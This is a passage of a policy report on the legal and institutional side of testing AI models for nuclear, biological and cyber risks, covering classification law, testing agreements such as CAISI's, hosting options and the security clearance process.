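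This case is a weak precedent. A single trial judge issued a temporary order, and no higher court ever decided whether the Constitution allows the government to suppress a secret that somebody worked out from public facts. It is also a weak example of enforcement. The injunction kept one magazine from publishing Morland's article for about six months, while any interested reader could infer from the lawsuit that he had probably got it right.

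### When a model combines public facts

Morland needed months of interviews. A language model has already been trained on a large share of the public literature, and people often use it to combine scattered facts. What happens if a privately owned model trained only on public text produces an answer that would be classified if a weapons laboratory had written it?

Under both legal systems, facts that are harmless individually can be secret in combination. The rules for Restricted Data distinguish two ways this can happen. In an association, a few facts reveal something new when someone combines them. For instance, it may be public that a certain factory makes a certain alloy and that the factory supplies only one weapon. Together, these facts reveal what the weapon contains. In a compilation, a large number of similar items become sensitive because they are well selected and arranged or because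 the collection is complete. A dangerous answer from a model will usually be an association, while a test set of 150 expert questions is closer to a compilation. Under the Restricted Data rules, nobody may mark individual paragraphs of a classified compilation as secret or open, so the whole document is treated as classified.

Outside the nuclear field, it is fairly clear that officials cannot classify a model's chemical or biological answer in a company's own logs. Executive Order 13526 lets them classify a compilation that reveals a connection its separate items don't, but only if the information meets the ordinary conditions, including government ownership or control. If a government tester asks the same model the same question, the government has produced the transcript and can classify it. The company remains free to publish its own copy, even if the two texts are identical, so the law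 does not already keep the worst biological answers secret.

There is no such gap for nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson think a model that gives instructions for a bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if every fact came from a public source. They point to John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 from public information. By their account, the government classified his work.

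If anyone can retrieve nuclear secrets from a model's published weights, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data from the moment training encoded the information. The developer of a closed model can filter its replies, so perhaps only the replies would count as Restricted Data. The regulations give this reading some support, since they define classified matter as anything, in any physical form, that "contains or reveals" classified information.

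But this reading has no obvious limit. A model that stores no passage about a weapon may still work out an answer from ordinary physics when a skilled person asks the right series of questions. If being able to derive a secret counts as containing it, then a good physicist's memory also contains Restricted Data. A narrower rule seems more workable, one that counts weights only if someone can extract the information reliably and without already knowing most of it. Neither Congress nor the courts have adopted such a rule.

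The intent requirement is also unsettled. To convict someone under the Act, prosecutors must show an intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. Zhang and Henderson write that Judge Warren seemed to infer reason to believe from the harmfulness of the article. They suggest that a company's public warnings about nuclear risk could be evidence that it had reason to believe. A developer that tests its models and reports the results would then, perversely, have a weaker defence than one that never tests.

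Some experts doubt that the problem exists yet. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, argues that a model that wasn't trained on nuclear secrets has none for a safeguard to protect. This is reasonable as a claim about what today's models are likely to contain, but it is weaker as a legal defence, because Morland and Phillips hadn't seen any secrets either. It also doesn't account for leaks, which do not declassify anything, so some of the public text that developers use in bulk to train models may still be classified.

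So far, the government and AI companies have mostly handled this through private cooperation. For example, the National Nuclear Security Administration prepared a list of nuclear indicators that it could share with Anthropic. Zhang and Henderson worry that such private arrangements work for a few large companies but leave out smaller developers, who have no obvious office to contact. They want the government to publish thresholds for when a model raises the issue and a clear process for having it evaluated. They also raise the more radical possibility that once ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, restricting information may be the wrong tool and governments should concentrate on later steps in building a weapon. That is persuasive for nuclear weapons, where materials are the main obstacle, but less so for biology.

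Governments face the same difficulty with their own archives. Klein (2024) warns in *AI and Declassification* that adversaries could use language models to exploit American transparency, a danger that reviewers who clear documents one at a time could easily miss.

### Secrecy that no law requires

Cryptographers tried a voluntary arrangement long before AI researchers did. In the late 1970s academics began publishing strong encryption methods, and the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, feared that its targets would adopt them. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors send the agency their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and an advisory committee would hear disputes, but authors could ignore the advice and publish anyway. The computer scientist George Davida, a member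 of the group, dissented. In 1978 the government had put a secrecy order on his patent application for an encryption device, then withdrawn it after protests.

The scheme depended entirely on goodwill, and in 1989 it failed to keep a paper private. Xerox submitted the paper, by its researcher Ralph Merkle, on new encryption methods, and the agency asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, agreed. But one of the paper's reviewers passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy activist, who put it on the internet. Gilmore had made no promises and had broken no secrecy law. Merkle presented the work at a conference the following year.

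The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of advanced AI, adopted a stricter policy with no outside reviewer. Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that MIRI would keep most new results internal unless someone specifically decided to release them. The institute feared that some of its ideas would help others build powerful AI sooner. Soares also argued that researchers think more freely if they don't have to consider whether each idea is safe to share.

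Two years later the institute reported that this research had largely failed. Its *2020 Updates and Strategy*, by Malo Bourgon, explained that its leaders no longer had enough hope in the new directions to keep them as the main effort. Secrecy can't fairly be blamed for the failure, since most ambitious research fails and the institute had published plenty of earlier work without solving the problem. But secrecy did prevent other researchers from learning which approaches had been tried and why they failed, and nobody outside the institute could have pointed out a mistake in 2019.

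In 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published a more detailed system, its *Internal Infohazard Policy*. It sorts information into three tiers. Secret information is limited to named individuals, private information is limited to a defined group such as the company's staff, and public information is open to anyone. Unlike with a general habit of silence, employees can check an idea's tier before talking about it, and other organisations can read the policy and decide whether to trust Conjecture with their own ideas. Conjecture, like MIRI, worried mainly about research that might speed up AI development, which no classification category was written to cover.

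The best argument for a voluntary policy is that it can protect an idea on the day someone has it, even in a field where the law has no definitions and no official would know what to classify. It also works across borders, so teams in London and California can follow the same policy without either government's involvement. But it doesn't bind people who never agreed to it, so it leaves the unilateralist's curse in place. The Atomic Energy Act does bind them, including an undergraduate working from library books.

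The law also restrains the people who keep the secrets. Under the Obama administration's order, officials may not classify information to hide a mistake, avoid embarrassment or hold back a competitor, and those who knowingly do so can face the same kinds of sanction as those who leak. Anyone with authorised access can challenge a classification without retaliation and take the case to an appeals panel. These safeguards have not prevented overclassification. Klein quotes Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, saying in 2023 that it undermines public trust. But employees of a private laboratory usually have no such panel to go to if they think their employer is calling a finding hazardous because it is embarrassing. A small team could offer a simple version of the appeal that Navaie proposes by naming one outside person who may read the closed material and overrule the managers.

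## Choosing a host and signing the agreement

AI companies have the unreleased models and governments have the classified information, so a team that needs both has to find a host with suitable premises and the right to hold the material. The team often also needs a second organisation to supply whatever the host lacks.

### What each host can offer

| Host | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
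| National laboratory | Weapons scientists, Restricted Data, classified supercomputers | The newest commercial models, spare staff time |
| Defence or intelligence agency | Reports on real adversaries, classified networks, cleared staff | Openness, and distance from its own military or spying work |
| Civilian testing centre | Access to unreleased models, specialists in testing them | Its own nuclear secrets and, in the US case, a permanent legal basis |
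| FFRDC | Cleared staff, access to both government and company data | Freedom to choose its customers |
| University's separate secure laboratory | Cleared premises and staff, links to a campus | Most students and foreign colleagues |
| Cleared nonprofit or contractor | Approved premises, specialists it can hire quickly | Its own threat data, independence from whoever pays |
| AI company | Every version of the model, its internals, computing power | Classified threat data, outsiders' trust |

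Three of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, work on nuclear weapons, so they have weapons designers on staff who can answer questions about bomb design. They also cover other fields, and Los Alamos has worked with OpenAI on biological uplift. But the weapons programme comes first, so a company with a release due next week can't expect a designer to be available in time.

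The National Security Agency knows how foreign hackers break into networks, which makes it a good judge of whether a model would help them. But it also breaks into networks itself, so if its testers find that a model is good at hacking, the agency has a reason to want the model for its own use and to keep the finding quiet.

A civilian testing centre such as CAISI has less of this conflict and can do unclassified work that outsiders may later read, but it has to get most of its threat data from other agencies. The UK AI Security Institute is in a similar position. It belongs to the science ministry and works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence.

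An FFRDC, a research centre that an outside organisation runs for a government sponsor, can see information that the government would not show an ordinary contractor, including other companies' secrets. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest and may not compete with private firms for most government work. These terms suit it to testing rival companies' models, and perhaps to checking other people's tests. The sponsor must approve any work an FFRDC does for a company. All but one of the Energy Department's national laboratories are FFRDCs.

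MIT Lincoln Laboratory is the standard example of a university's separate secure laboratory. MIT has run it for the Defense Department since 1951 in Lexington, Massachusetts, well away from the Cambridge campus. In 2002 an MIT faculty committee recommended against classified research on campus and against thesis research that needs classified material. This separation lets foreign students join any project on campus and lets professors do classified work in Lexington. But a doctoral student who gets her best result in Lexington may be unable to put it in her thesis.

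Cleared contractors and nonprofits can often hire a virologist or a hacker faster than an agency can. But they receive classified material only for a particular government purpose, so a nonprofit can't demand threat data just because its project is worthwhile. The nonprofit may also hope for more business from the company it is evaluating.

Most testing starts at the AI company, which can examine the model throughout training and fix a problem the same day. The weakness is that the company is evaluating its own model.

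A sensible rule is to pick the least restrictive host that has the one thing the project can't do without. The virology group from the earlier sections can probably stay at its university and ask a civilian testing centre to look at the worst transcripts. A team comparing a model's answers with real weapon designs has to go to a weapons laboratory.

That team also can't type its questions into the developer's ordinary website, because the company's servers would then hold the secrets. Either the developer installs the model on approved government computers, which means trusting the government with its weights, or a cloud company runs it on servers approved for classified data. Commercial deals have made this easier. Axios reported in November 2024 that Anthropic had just partnered with the software company Palantir and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI announced in early 2026 that it would put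 models on the Pentagon's classified network (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). A test can use the same kind of approved servers.

### How the 2024 memorandum divided the work

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also known as NSM-25, is the clearest public plan for dividing AI testing among US agencies. It put the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, in charge of voluntary unclassified testing before release, except for nuclear risks, which it assigned to the Energy Department. Other agencies were to do the classified tests. The memorandum's deadlines ran from 24 October 2024.

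| Risk | Who was responsible | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | National Security Agency | Become able to run rapid classified tests | 120 days (21 February 2025) |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department, mainly through NNSA | Seek to become able to run rapid classified and unclassified tests | 120 days (21 February 2025) |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | Finish initial evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of NNSA receiving it | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
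| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | Report to the president, then at least yearly | 270 days (21 July 2025) |
| Chemical and biological | Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute | Write a roadmap for classified tests | 210 days (22 May 2025) |
| Chemical and biological | Energy Department | Set up a pilot project with facilities for classified tests | 270 days (21 July 2025) |
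| Cyber, chemical, biological and autonomy (unclassified) | AI Safety Institute | Try to test at least two frontier models before release | 180 days (22 April 2025) |

The nuclear instructions were the most detailed. NNSA was to build automated tests, an interface for human red-teamers, and the technical and legal means to move companies' models into its facilities quickly and securely. It also had to test models largely unmodified and, where appropriate, after changes that might make them more capable.

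The chemical and biological instructions were more cautious, with a roadmap and a pilot before any regular testing. One concern was that other countries might mistake the tests for work on new weapons. The risk is real, because a secret government project that asks an AI model how to spread a pathogen could look like a weapons programme to outsiders.

Biden also told agencies to send their test results to the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If any agency found that a model could seriously endanger the public, the institute would be the main channel for telling the developer. This would have spared companies conflicting messages from several agencies, though the institute might still have had to warn a developer without being free to explain why.

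All the deadlines in the table fell after Biden left office in January 2025. On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced the memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the old memorandum burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers.

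None of the 2024 deadlines is therefore still in force, and neither is the division of labour as a presidential order. The new memorandum is mostly about getting AI into military and intelligence use, but it does contain some testing:

- Officials had 90 days to plan secure computing facilities, including a test range for national security uses of AI, if there is money for it.
- Defence, energy and intelligence officials had 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint red-teaming.
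- The National Security Agency and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit standard test methods, classified where necessary.

The published text does not order anyone to test commercial models for nuclear, chemical or biological misuse, and the Commerce Secretary is not among the officials it addresses. A classified annex may contain further requirements.

The tests can continue without the old order. The Energy Department still controls Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act, so it would be hard for anyone else to lead classified nuclear testing. CAISI has agreements with developers, and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives it the lead on assessments of models related to national security, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc,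 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. But the public timetable, which had allowed outsiders to ask whether an agency was late, is gone.

### The legal instruments

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and premises but cannot pay the partner. The partner may contribute money and work, and gets the option of an exclusive licence, in an agreed field, to inventions the laboratory's staff make under the agreement. The laboratory can also keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years. A CRADA suits a project both sides want to develop, such as a new classifier or a better testing method.

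A developer that only wants a question answered can instead pay a national laboratory to answer it. The Energy Department calls such arrangements Strategic Partnership Projects. The sponsor normally pays the full cost, the department must approve the work, and the laboratory may not compete directly with private firms. The arrangement is simple, but the public may learn very little from a test that a company has bought for its own use.

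A memorandum of understanding sets out who intends to do what. It usually transfers no money and creates no legally enforceable duties, so it is quick to sign and easy to abandon. The AI Safety Institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic took this form.

The term "testing agreement" has no fixed legal meaning. It can refer to a memorandum, a CRADA or an ordinary contract that covers access to a model and the handling of the results. A project may need more than one agreement. For example, a developer might sign a testing agreement with CAISI, which then arranges for a national laboratory to run the nuclear part under a separate agreement with the Energy Department. The developer should ask to see the terms of that second agreement, because its model will go to the laboratory.

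### Terms to settle before the work starts

The title of the document matters less than whether it settles the following points.

- **Model version.** A developer may keep training a model after lending it out. The agreement should identify the exact version, its tools and its standing instructions, and require the developer to report any later changes.
- **Reduced safeguards.** Testers need to know which safeguards the developer has removed. A model that no longer refuses requests may still have a classifier that blocks its most dangerous replies, in which case the test will underestimate it.
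- **Transcripts.** The developer wants the transcripts so that it can fix the model, but a government host may classify its own copy. The two sides can agree that the developer will at least receive a list of weak areas that the host has cleared for release.
- **Ownership of results.** "Results" can mean the scores, the test questions or the software. A host that hands over its questions with the scores can't trust them for that developer's next model.
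- **Publication.** The developer should get a fixed number of days to remove trade secrets, without a veto, and a government host will also check for classified information. It helps to agree in advance on a minimum that will be public, such as the version and the date of the test.
- **Payment.** A developer that pays for everything can decline to pay for a second test after a bad result. Public money avoids this problem but may run out when the budget changes.

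The agreement should also name the person testers should contact first if they find an urgent danger. Otherwise, they may lose days asking lawyers whom they are allowed to tell.

### The CAISI agreements

CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI brought the number of participating developers to five, including OpenAI and Anthropic, whose earlier agreements were renegotiated. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has made CAISI the main contact for companies that want their commercial models tested, so a developer can start there instead of approaching each agency separately.

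The public terms cover some of the questions in the list. According to NIST, the agreements provide for the reduced safeguards and classified testing mentioned earlier, and they also let CAISI test models after release and evaluators from other agencies take part. NIST's announcement gives no details about transcripts, ownership, publication or payment, so another developer or a university would have to negotiate those points without a public example to copy.

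CAISI brings in the other agencies through the interagency taskforce described earlier, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). It covers nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, along with critical infrastructure and conventional military abilities. At its launch, NIST said that members would contribute expertise and technical infrastructure, develop new tests together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. The arrangement makes sense because CAISI can borrow weapons designers instead of employing its own, but the quality of a test then depends on whether another agency can spare the right person when needed.

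NIST says CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, but these were not necessarily published. From this number alone, outsiders can't tell how many different models CAISI tested, how hard the testers tried, or whether any developer changed its plans as a result. The number is decent evidence that companies cooperate, but it is almost no help in judging whether their models are safe.

CAISI is also trying to reduce how much each side has to reveal. In March 2026 it joined with OpenMined, a nonprofit, to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential, as Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. If this works, some arguments over transcripts and trade secrets should be easier to settle.

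The agreements are voluntary, and the centre's own position is not very secure. In May 2026 it still had no permanent legal standing, though some lawmakers had drafted bills to provide it. Tom's Hardware reports that the administration forced out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and White House officials reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the job. In November, after the centre had become CAISSI, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer that agreed to lend an unreleased model to a scientific agency might reasonably want to know who else will hear about the results.

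### When politics interrupts the work

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how a disagreement over the use of AI models can threaten safety testing. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The formal notice followed on 5 March. Federal rules define such a risk as the risk that an adversary might sabotage or spy on a system, according to Military Times' *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk ‘effective immediately’* (2026).

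The dispute was not about safety tests, but the order made no obvious exception for them. Staff throughout Lawrence Livermore, one of the three weapons laboratories, had access to Claude at the time, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Hegseth also said military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic. R&D World's *Can your lab still use Claude?* describes contractors and federally funded laboratories trying to work out whether even summarising papers with Claude could endanger their government work, and a contractor with that worry would hesitate to test Claude.

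The dispute apparently did not interrupt safety testing at CAISI, or at least not for long. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted on 21 April that CAISI had reportedly been testing Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had decided not to release publicly because of its hacking ability. Anthropic and CAISI had renegotiated their agreement by early May. A federal judge in California had issued a preliminary injunction in Anthropic's favour on 26 March, which may have helped.

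Even the Pentagon's own agencies seem to have made exceptions. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos in April, according to an Axios report that Reuters could not immediately verify (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). However, using a model is not the same as testing its dangers. Meanwhile, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks and was a founding member of TRAINS, reportedly had no access to Mythos.

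The answer for nuclear testing is less clear. In early March an NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. The public record does not show whether NNSA's tests stopped, continued or resumed later. This gap is awkward because Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* had offered the joint project as a blueprint for any developer that wanted to work with NNSA.

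The courts have since reached different conclusions about two parallel designations. On 27 August the California judge, Rita Lin, permanently blocked Hegseth's designation under a military procurement law, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* notes that she cited the government's continuing talks with Anthropic about Mythos as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on the other designation, which rests on a different rule. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of Defense Department work but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

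After the September ruling, a Defense Department centre such as Lincoln Laboratory looks like a risky place to test Claude, but the ruling does not directly apply to CAISI or the Energy Department's laboratories. A team that wants to compare several companies' models should therefore check whether its host is allowed to test all of them.

Similar disputes may happen again. The White House memorandum of June 2026 requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing, but the head of the agency must report each one to the White House. Testing could therefore continue during another dispute if a senior official is willing to ask for it.

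A developer can keep its testing agreement separate from any sales contract, so that a dispute over one does not automatically end the other. The agreement should also cover what happens to the model and the transcripts if either side has to stop. For unclassified work, the team can keep its questions and scoring method in a form that another host, such as the UK institute, could take over within a few weeks. A nuclear team does not have this fallback, because it cannot simply move Restricted Data to another host.

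## Clearing people and premises

A team that has signed an agreement with a weapons laboratory may still be months away from its first classified test, because its researchers need security clearances and their employer may need one too.

Suppose a machine-learning researcher at a small AI company wants to join the last section's nuclear team, which compares a model's answers with real weapon designs. She is an American citizen and has never worked for the government.

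### From sponsor to clearance

Researchers can't apply for a security clearance on their own. A federal agency or a cleared company has to sponsor them, and the sponsor must have a job or contract for them that requires access to classified information. This rule stops most independent safety researchers, although a cleared organisation can take them on as consultants and sponsor them that way.

Next she fills in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than 100 pages. It covers where she has lived and worked for the past ten years, as well as her relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts and drug use. Lying on the form is a crime and can do more damage than the truth would. The government is introducing a simpler form. It collected only about 300 of them between April and June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability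 Council, the group of officials responsible for reforming federal vetting.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most investigations. For a Secret clearance, it mainly checks records, such as criminal and credit histories. For Top Secret, an investigator also interviews the applicant and people who know them. The investigator has more to check if a researcher has worked with colleagues in several countries.

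A different official, the adjudicator, decides whether the findings raise too much doubt about the applicant. Adjudicators follow 13 published guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, money, drugs and past handling of protected information. They weigh the applicant's life as a whole, so a debt she has since paid off may not count against her. An applicant who is denied clearance normally receives written reasons and can appeal.

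A researcher who is granted a clearance attends a security briefing and signs a nondisclosure agreement that has no end date. She may read only what her work requires, and the person holding a document must agree that she needs it. This restriction can hinder research. For example, if she may see a model's scores on a group of questions but not the questions themselves, she can't easily tell whether an odd result comes from the model or from a badly written question.

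The checks continue for as long as a person has access. The government used to reinvestigate people every few years, but DCSA stopped ordering those reviews in June 2026. Automated searches now send an alert when they find a new arrest, debt or similar event. An unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new programme even while she keeps working on her current one. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that companies have asked the agency how long it expects to take to handle alerts. The Department of Homeland Security reviews its own alerts in 13 days on average.

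### Which clearance opens what

The Energy Department has its own clearances, called L and Q, because it controls Restricted Data. The table compares them with the ordinary kinds.

| Access | What the holder may see, given a need to know | Investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Ordinary classified information up to Secret | Mostly records |
| Top Secret | Ordinary classified information up to Top Secret | Records and interviews |
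| Compartmented access | Particular intelligence or special programmes | As for Top Secret, sometimes with a polygraph |
| L | Ordinary classified information up to Secret, and Confidential Restricted Data | As for Secret |
| Q | Ordinary classified information up to Top Secret, and Restricted Data at every level | As for Top Secret |

The researcher needs a Q clearance, because weapon designs are usually Secret Restricted Data or higher. An L clearance would let her work at the laboratory but not see the material the project is about. The department also sorts weapon data into categories called Sigmas, some of which need separate approval, so she might need more than a Q clearance.

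### How long it takes

Contractors waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one, according to September 2026 DCSA figures reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. The Top Secret figure consists of 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. Since adjudication takes longer than investigation, hiring more investigators would not remove most of the delay. These figures are only a rough guide to waits for a Q clearance, because the Energy Department does its own adjudication.

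An AI company should plan around the contractor figures. The Performance Accountability Council's government-wide averages look much better, but they leave out the slowest tenth of cases and include a very large number of military recruits (ClearanceJobs, *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process*, 2026). In the first three months of 2026, they were 148 days for high-risk positions, which include Top Secret, and 85 days for moderate-risk positions, which include Secret. The council's targets are 75 and 40 days.

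It is hard to say whether contractors' waits are getting shorter. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, found that processing times for initial Top Secret clearances grew longer from fiscal year 2022 to 2025. The government-wide average for high-risk cases has since fallen from 220 days to 148 in two quarters. The older contractor figures, such as the 156 days for Secret clearances in ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), covered only the fastest 90% of cases, so they aren't fairly comparable with the new ones. GAO also cites a 2023 review of seven intelligence organisations, which found that several did not record their processing times accurately.

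Official clearance times also exclude the time spent finding a sponsor and the briefing that follows the decision. They run from when an agency begins collecting the applicant's information to when someone records the decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

AI models change quickly by comparison. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into a single capability index. The median model to lead that index has stayed on top for about 49 days, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Dividing each clearance waiting time by 49 gives a rough estimate of how many models lead the index during the wait.

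| Case | Average wait | Leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor, Top Secret, all cases | 243 days | 5.0 |
| Contractor, Secret, all cases | 197 days | 4.0 |
| Government-wide, high risk, fastest 90% | 148 days | 3.0 |
| Government-wide, moderate risk, fastest 90% | 85 days | 1.7 |

The actual count over one recent period was slightly higher. If the researcher's case had started on 9 October 2025, when GPT-5 Pro led the index, and had taken the average 243 days, she would have got her clearance on 9 June 2026. By then, six more models had set records on Epoch AI's list: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and, that same day, Claude Fable 5. Some of those leads were within the index's margin of error, so not all six models were clearly better than the ones before them.

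This comparison exaggerates the problem for a permanent testing team, whose members can use the same clearances for one model after another. The problem is much greater when a project needs someone new. A 2026 executive order encourages developers to give the government 30 days with their most advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). An expert who applies for a clearance when those 30 days begin will almost certainly not receive it in time to take part in the testing.

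### Who cannot or will not apply

Foreign nationals, including permanent residents, cannot hold a US clearance. In rare cases the government grants a foreigner with unusual skills a limited access authorisation, but this goes no higher than Secret and doesn't cover Restricted Data. Dual citizens can apply, though adjudicators will look at how they use the other citizenship.

This citizenship rule excludes a large share of the field. The *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, by the think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the top researchers working at American institutions in 2022, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, so about 63% had taken it abroad. The share without citizenship must be somewhat lower, since some of them have become Americans, and the figures are now four years old. But if a laboratory picked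 its AI team purely on merit, many members would probably be barred from its secure rooms.

Excluding uncleared researchers makes the team smaller and its software harder to debug. They can still write the testing software, but they can't watch it fail on the real questions, and the cleared members may not be able to tell them exactly what went wrong, so a bug that would take an afternoon to fix in an open laboratory can take weeks.

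US citizens may also have trouble getting a clearance. The guidelines treat close relatives abroad, foreign property and foreign business interests as possible sources of pressure, especially in countries hostile to the United States. The concern is reasonable, since a foreign government can threaten someone's parents. But it most affects immigrants, who make up a large share of AI researchers.

Current illegal drug use rules a person out, and adjudicators apply federal law even in states that allow cannabis. Past use is less serious if the applicant has stopped and is honest about it. Large unpaid debts also count against people, because someone short of money may be easier to bribe. A big mortgage is unlikely to be a problem for a researcher with a regular salary.

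Other people could get a clearance but don't want one. Compartmented access usually requires a lifelong promise to submit relevant writing for official review before publication. That is a lot to ask of an academic, or of a safety researcher who wants to be free to criticise the government. The wait also discourages people. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified candidates have given up on government work rather than go through vetting. No official figure shows how many were AI researchers.

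### Clearing the company

The researcher's employer needs its own approval, called a facility clearance, before its staff can see classified information in their work for it. To apply, the company needs a sponsor that has classified work to give it. Its top manager and security officer must also get personal clearances. If the founder who runs the company isn't an American citizen, the company may have to put its classified work in a subsidiary run by someone who is.

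The government also checks for foreign ownership, control or influence. The company must disclose foreign directors, foreign shareholders with 5% or more, and significant foreign loans and income. If a foreign investor is small and passive, a board resolution that keeps it away from classified work may be enough. If a foreign owner controls the company, the owner may have to hand control of the cleared business to government-approved American citizens whom it can't direct.

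These rules are awkward for AI start-ups, which often raise large sums quickly and sometimes from foreign government funds. A new investment can require a fresh look at whether the company meets them. Companies have 30 days to report such changes in full, and the Information Security Oversight Office's *NISPPAC Public Meeting Report* (2026) records a speaker's request for more time. She also urged DCSA not to force universities through a process that mirrors the one for companies. Her concern is reasonable because a university has no shareholders, and its governing board can include dozens of people with no interest in the classified project.

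A company with a facility clearance also needs approved storage before it can keep classified material on its premises. For compartmented intelligence, it needs an accredited room called a sensitive compartmented information facility. Officials check the room's walls, doors, alarms and soundproofing, and staff leave their phones outside. Building such a room can take longer than clearing the people who will use it.

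The computers in the room need their own approval, which depends on their exact hardware and software. This is inconvenient for AI researchers, who are used to downloading a new software library whenever they need one. On an isolated classified computer, someone has to check the library and carry it in. The team also needs enough specialised chips inside the room to run a large model, because it can't rent more from an unapproved commercial cloud. Anything that has been on the classified side, even an ordinary error log, normally stays there until an authorised reviewer releases it.

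The small company in the example should therefore avoid building its own secure room if it can. It could instead lend the researcher to the laboratory as a consultant. The laboratory would then sponsor her clearance and provide the premises, the classified information and the computer, while the company continued its open work.

### Security check and developed vetting in Britain

The United Kingdom also requires a sponsor. Its two main clearances are the security check (SC) and developed vetting (DV). SC allows regular access to Secret information and occasional supervised access to Top Secret, while DV allows regular access to Top Secret. SC relies on a questionnaire and on criminal, credit and MI5 records. DV adds a long personal interview, a closer look at the applicant's finances, and references from people who know them.

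For AI research, the biggest difference between the British and American systems is how they treat nationality. Britain has no general rule against clearing foreigners, though it reserves some posts for British citizens. Officials care more about how long an applicant has lived in Britain, because they can check little about years spent elsewhere. They usually look for about five years' residence for Security Check (SC) clearance and ten for Developed Vetting (DV), but they can make exceptions. A Canadian scientist who has lived in London since her doctorate may qualify for British clearance, but one who has lived in California for just as long does not qualify for American clearance.

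This gives Britain an advantage in hiring for sensitive work up to the Secret level, but it helps much less with nuclear weapons work. An American laboratory can show a British visitor Restricted Data only under an agreement between the two governments, and a British clearance alone doesn't entitle anyone to enter.

### When a clearance isn't enough

People can also be ruled out for reasons that aren't in the 13 guidelines. Collin Burns lost the job of directing CAISI within days in April 2026, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic. He had moved across the country to take the job, according to Tom's Hardware.

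Published accounts of Burns's removal differ. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a *Washington Post* report that Burns was removed once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. In that article, a Commerce official thanked Burns and did not suggest that he had done anything wrong.

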